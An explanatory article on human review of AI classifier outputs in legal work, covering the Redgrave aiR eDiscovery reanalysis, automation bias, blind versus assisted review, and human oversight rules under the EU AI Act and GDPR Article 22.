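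*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, a reanalysis by Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, compares the expert's labels with those of the junior contract lawyers on the review team. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted, which implies that the lawyers accepted about 8% of the documents the expert considered nonresponsive.

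Given these rates, 15% seems like a fair assumption, or even a generous one. If half of the 200 flagged documents were truly responsive, reviewers with these rates would mislabel about 42 of the 200, bringing the total to 66 errors.

That calculation treats the expert as correct, but experts disagree too. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one calls responsive. The expert and the contract lawyers had an overlap of 0.32. In earlier studies of professional reviewers, overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When a state archivist judged the same records twice, his two sets of judgments had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the category.

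Cormack and Grossman point out that disagreement between two reviews doesn't make either unreasonable. But it complicates review, because a lawyer who changes a flagged label may only be replacing one defensible reading with another. If one lawyer labels the cases that set the threshold and another reviews the flagged ones, the firm is also using two standards. Both lawyers should work from the same written instructions and label some of the same cases, so the firm can see how much they differ.

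### Who had the final say in the Redgrave study

Recall was 87.7% for aiR (95% interval 78% to 94%) and 64.4% for the lawyers working with the older classifier, Relativity Assisted Learning (52% to 75%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain. But the two figures measure different procedures. A document counted as found by the older process only if the classifier put it forward and a contract lawyer accepted it, whereas aiR's label was final.

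Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same person or tool making the final decision in both procedures.

| | Contract lawyers decide | Tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| aiR for Review | 59.5% | 88% |
| Relativity Assisted Learning | 64% | 97.2% |

When the lawyers decide, aiR loses its advantage, because they had rejected many of the responsive documents it found. Under that rule, no tool could have been credited with more than about 66% of the documents the expert wanted, since the lawyers rejected the other 34%. The reanalysis therefore attributes most of the gap to who had the final say and to different ideas of what "responsive" meant. The person who wrote aiR's prompt may have understood the term more as the expert did.

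The older classifier's 97.2% isn't a clear advantage either. It appears to count all 34,409 of the 45,004 documents that the classifier sent to the lawyers. By the expert's standard, only about 9% of those would be responsive, compared with 28.6% of the documents aiR selected. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using the older classifier this way would probably be disproportionate. They have an interest in the outcome, because they developed two of the rival methods the paper recommends.

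One of those methods, S-CAL, learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, yet its overlap with the expert was 0.36, higher than the lawyers' 0.32. The difference is small, but a model can plausibly be more consistent than the people who trained it, because their errors partly cancel out across many examples. aiR came closest to the expert, with 0.42 on its strict setting. A contract lawyer's judgment of an unclear document is therefore not necessarily better than a model's.

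The time savings also depend on whether lawyers must approve the documents aiR selects. Keeling reports 18 hours of attorney time for aiR and 1,123 hours for the 24-person team. aiR selected about 22% of the sample, which suggests it would select about 10,000 documents from the whole collection. If the contract lawyers had to approve each one at the pace of the original review, they would need roughly 250 to 330 more hours. The time saving would still be large, at about 70% or more instead of 98%.

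These results all come from one case, one review team and one set of prompts. The reanalysis also reuses labels that the lawyers gave without seeing aiR's reasons. If they had read those reasons, they might have accepted more of the documents aiR found, rightly or wrongly.

### When reviewers see the prediction first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A lawyer who sees "privileged" above an email before reading it may look for signs of legal advice and stop at the first one. The bias does the most damage inside the review band, where the label is often wrong. If the reviewer in the 1,000-case example accepts the classifier's label on half of the flagged cases without checking, and judges the other half with a 15% error rate, 43 errors remain in the band. The total across all 1,000 cases is 67, only 13 fewer than before the reviewer read the 200 flagged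 cases.

Sargeant and colleagues cite many studies in which people followed a model's recommendation even when it was wrong. Several of the studies found that people were more likely to accept a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. Warnings may not help much. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score from a tool called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means to evaluate the tool and the score still anchors their judgment.

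Explanations can lead reviewers to repeat a model's mistakes. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people the key phrases behind a confident prediction and asked them to guess the document's label. An explanation of a wrong prediction scored well if it led people to the same wrong label. Such explanations are useful for finding out why a model fails, but a reviewer needs explanations that help them notice the error. For uncertain predictions, they showed people the model's label, its probability, and the evidence for and against it, then asked them to choose the correct label without seeing the document. A legal review tool could also show both sides, but the lawyer should still read the document.

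Predictions can also help reviewers. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, had people check government records for sensitive information before release. Participants worked without predictions, with predictions from a simulated classifier of moderate accuracy, and with perfect predictions. Both kinds of prediction made them faster and more accurate. They did not agree with the classifier significantly more often when it was more confident, so showing a confidence score alongside the label may add little. However, the benefit of predictions may not carry over to a review band, because the classifier is least accurate on flagged documents.

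Confident wording seems to have a stronger effect, at least when people can't easily check the answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer, and they relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam-style questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

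Multiplying reliance by the error rate gives a nearly 10% risk that someone accepts a wrong answer because it sounds certain. This assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally, which is reasonable here because the participants never saw the answers. A lawyer with the document at hand should do better, though perhaps not when tired and facing a large backlog.

#### Learning to check

Seeing errors may make people more careful. In the second half of their chatbot study, John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India. About 79% had come across a citation that an AI had invented, and 53% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". Students who had seen several fakes averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they verified citations, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Most knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71% had received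 no formal training in using AI ethically.

John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after an AI has misled them. The reverse is just as likely, since students who check more citations will find more fakes. The answers are also self-reported, and the sample was not random.

A firm can deliberately expose reviewers to wrong labels by adding cases with known wrong labels to the review queue, for example 20 in every 500. These tests also let the firm measure how often its reviewers accept a wrong label. The firm should tell reviewers that the tests exist and keep the planted labels out of the final record.

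#### Showing a set of labels

Another option is to show the reviewer a conformal prediction set instead of a single label. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the true label equally often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) cautions that it's unclear how a guarantee about average coverage should inform a person's decision about a single case.

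With two labels, the prediction set for a flagged case usually contains both, so showing it doesn't anchor the reviewer on either label and has the same effect as hiding the prediction. Sets are more informative when there are more than two labels. In contract checking, a set of "contradicted" and "not mentioned" would let the lawyer focus on whether the contract addresses the point. But if the set omits the right label, the lawyer may never consider it.

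### Blind review and assisted review

In blind review, the lawyer labels the document before seeing the classifier's prediction, while in assisted review the lawyer sees the prediction from the start. Assisted review is usually faster, but it hides cases where the lawyer and the classifier would have disagreed independently, which are useful because they show that at least one of them is wrong.

In the 1,000-case example, a blind reviewer with a 15% error rate disagrees with the classifier on about 69 of the 200 flagged cases. The firm can send those to a second reviewer. The table assumes that the second reviewer is also wrong 15% of the time and that everyone's mistakes are independent.

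| Treatment of the 200 flagged cases | Reviews | Errors left among them | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 56 | 80 |
| Assisted, half of the labels accepted unchecked | 200 | 43 | 67 |
| Blind, one reviewer | 200 | 30 | 54 |
| Blind, disagreements to a second reviewer | 269 | 19 | 43 |
| Perfect reviewer | 200 | 0 | 24 |

The second reviewer removes 11 errors in 69 extra reviews, which is more per review than the 26 errors the first reviewer removes in 200. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a document that confuses the classifier often confuses lawyers too, and nobody rechecks the cases where the classifier and the first reviewer give the same wrong answer.

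Redgrave's expert used a version of this procedure. After the blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that he had labelled not responsive and aiR had labelled responsive, this time with access to aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed his label on 10 of them. Keeling presents this as evidence that aiR helped an expert find material he had missed, and some of the 10 probably were oversights.

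But the test can't separate corrections from automation bias. An expert who rereads 151 documents without help would change some labels too, as the archivist did. The expert also reread only documents that the tool alone had called responsive, so every change brought the expert closer to the tool. A fairer test would include documents that only the expert had called responsive, and would show the tool's reasons for a random half of the documents.

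When time is short, a firm can hide the classifier's prediction from reviewers only where a wrong prediction would do more harm. In privilege review, for example, lawyers could see the prediction when the classifier predicts that a document should be withheld, but not when it predicts that the document can be released.

### What the absence of a flag signals

A flag is a warning to be careful, and a lawyer may take its absence as a sign that care isn't needed. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, people trusted plain replies with no expression of certainty, such as "The answer is", even more than strongly worded ones. An unflagged label resembles a plain reply. Only 3% of the unflagged predictions in the 1,000-case example are wrong, so a lawyer who spot-checks 50 of them has about a 22% chance of finding no errors. A lawyer who finds none may reasonably stop checking.

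Sargeant and colleagues are concerned that when a system withholds only its uncertain predictions, people judge those cases for themselves but may approve the certain predictions with little scrutiny. The yellow flags that Sargeant and colleagues prefer can have a similar effect, and people start to ignore the flags if too many cases carry one.

Software can reduce the problem by showing whether a lawyer has read each document. "Not read by a lawyer" is more informative than a missing flag, especially for a colleague who opens the file months later and sees only "not privileged". The firm could add the error rate from its latest audit: "not read by a lawyer; about 3% of unreviewed labels are wrong".

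### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A law firm's privilege classifier is generally outside this category because the firm isn't acting for a court.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of which software is exempt from the high-risk rules. Software that sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that also recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond purely technical checks, loses the exemption even if court staff review the recommendation. A court therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising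 that a person will check the flagged cases.

The rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for this group of systems. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the date from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons for amending the Act.

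The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected performance, interpret the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The oversight must be in proportion to the risk.

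The article doesn't require a person to read every output. It does require two people to confirm each match by certain biometric systems, so the legislators could have required individual checks more widely if they had wanted them. Reviewing only flagged cases could therefore be part of lawful oversight, but it's unlikely to be enough alone. Staff can't reverse an unflagged prediction before it takes effect if they had no chance to see it, or notice unexpected performance among predictions that nobody samples. A court would need at least a random audit and a practical way to reopen any automated result. For a recommendation that could end someone's claim, proportionate oversight probably means a person reading every case.

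*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. In a review scheme, the organisation using the system often controls that context. A court's managers, for example, might decide how many flagged cases each clerk gets per day and whether clerks see the prediction first. A warning in the provider's manual cannot make up for a quota that leaves two minutes per case.

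### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, both inside and outside courts. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

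Having a person sign off on the result may not be enough to avoid the prohibition. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. By the same reasoning, a classifier's label could count as the decision if a lawyer must approve each label but almost never changes one.

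Labelling a company's emails as privileged would rarely meet the conditions of Article 22, because it isn't normally a decision about a person that significantly affects them. Turning away a legal-aid applicant could well meet them. The article applies to each decision separately, so carefully reviewing 200 flagged complaints would not satisfy it for applicants among the other 800 whom the system rejects automatically, unless an exception applies.

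The group could instead automate only the favourable result. Every complaint that the classifier labels "violation" would go forward to a lawyer, and a lawyer would also read every complaint labelled "no violation" before anyone rejects it, so no applicant would lose help without a human decision. This would save less time, but it fits Saka's results on human rights cases, which supported automating only "violation" predictions. The lawyer reading the "no violation" complaints would need the authority and time to disagree with the classifier.

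A European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objects to the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped it.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its restrictions on solely automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues explain that since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations there may generally make such decisions if they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which many human rights complaints contain.

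A UK decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and the government can define what that means. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, because the safeguards for solely automated decisions then no longer apply. They recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and whether and why the reviewer agreed. Such a log would also reveal a reviewer who agrees with 199 of 200 flagged predictions when about 56 of the 200 are expected to be wrong.
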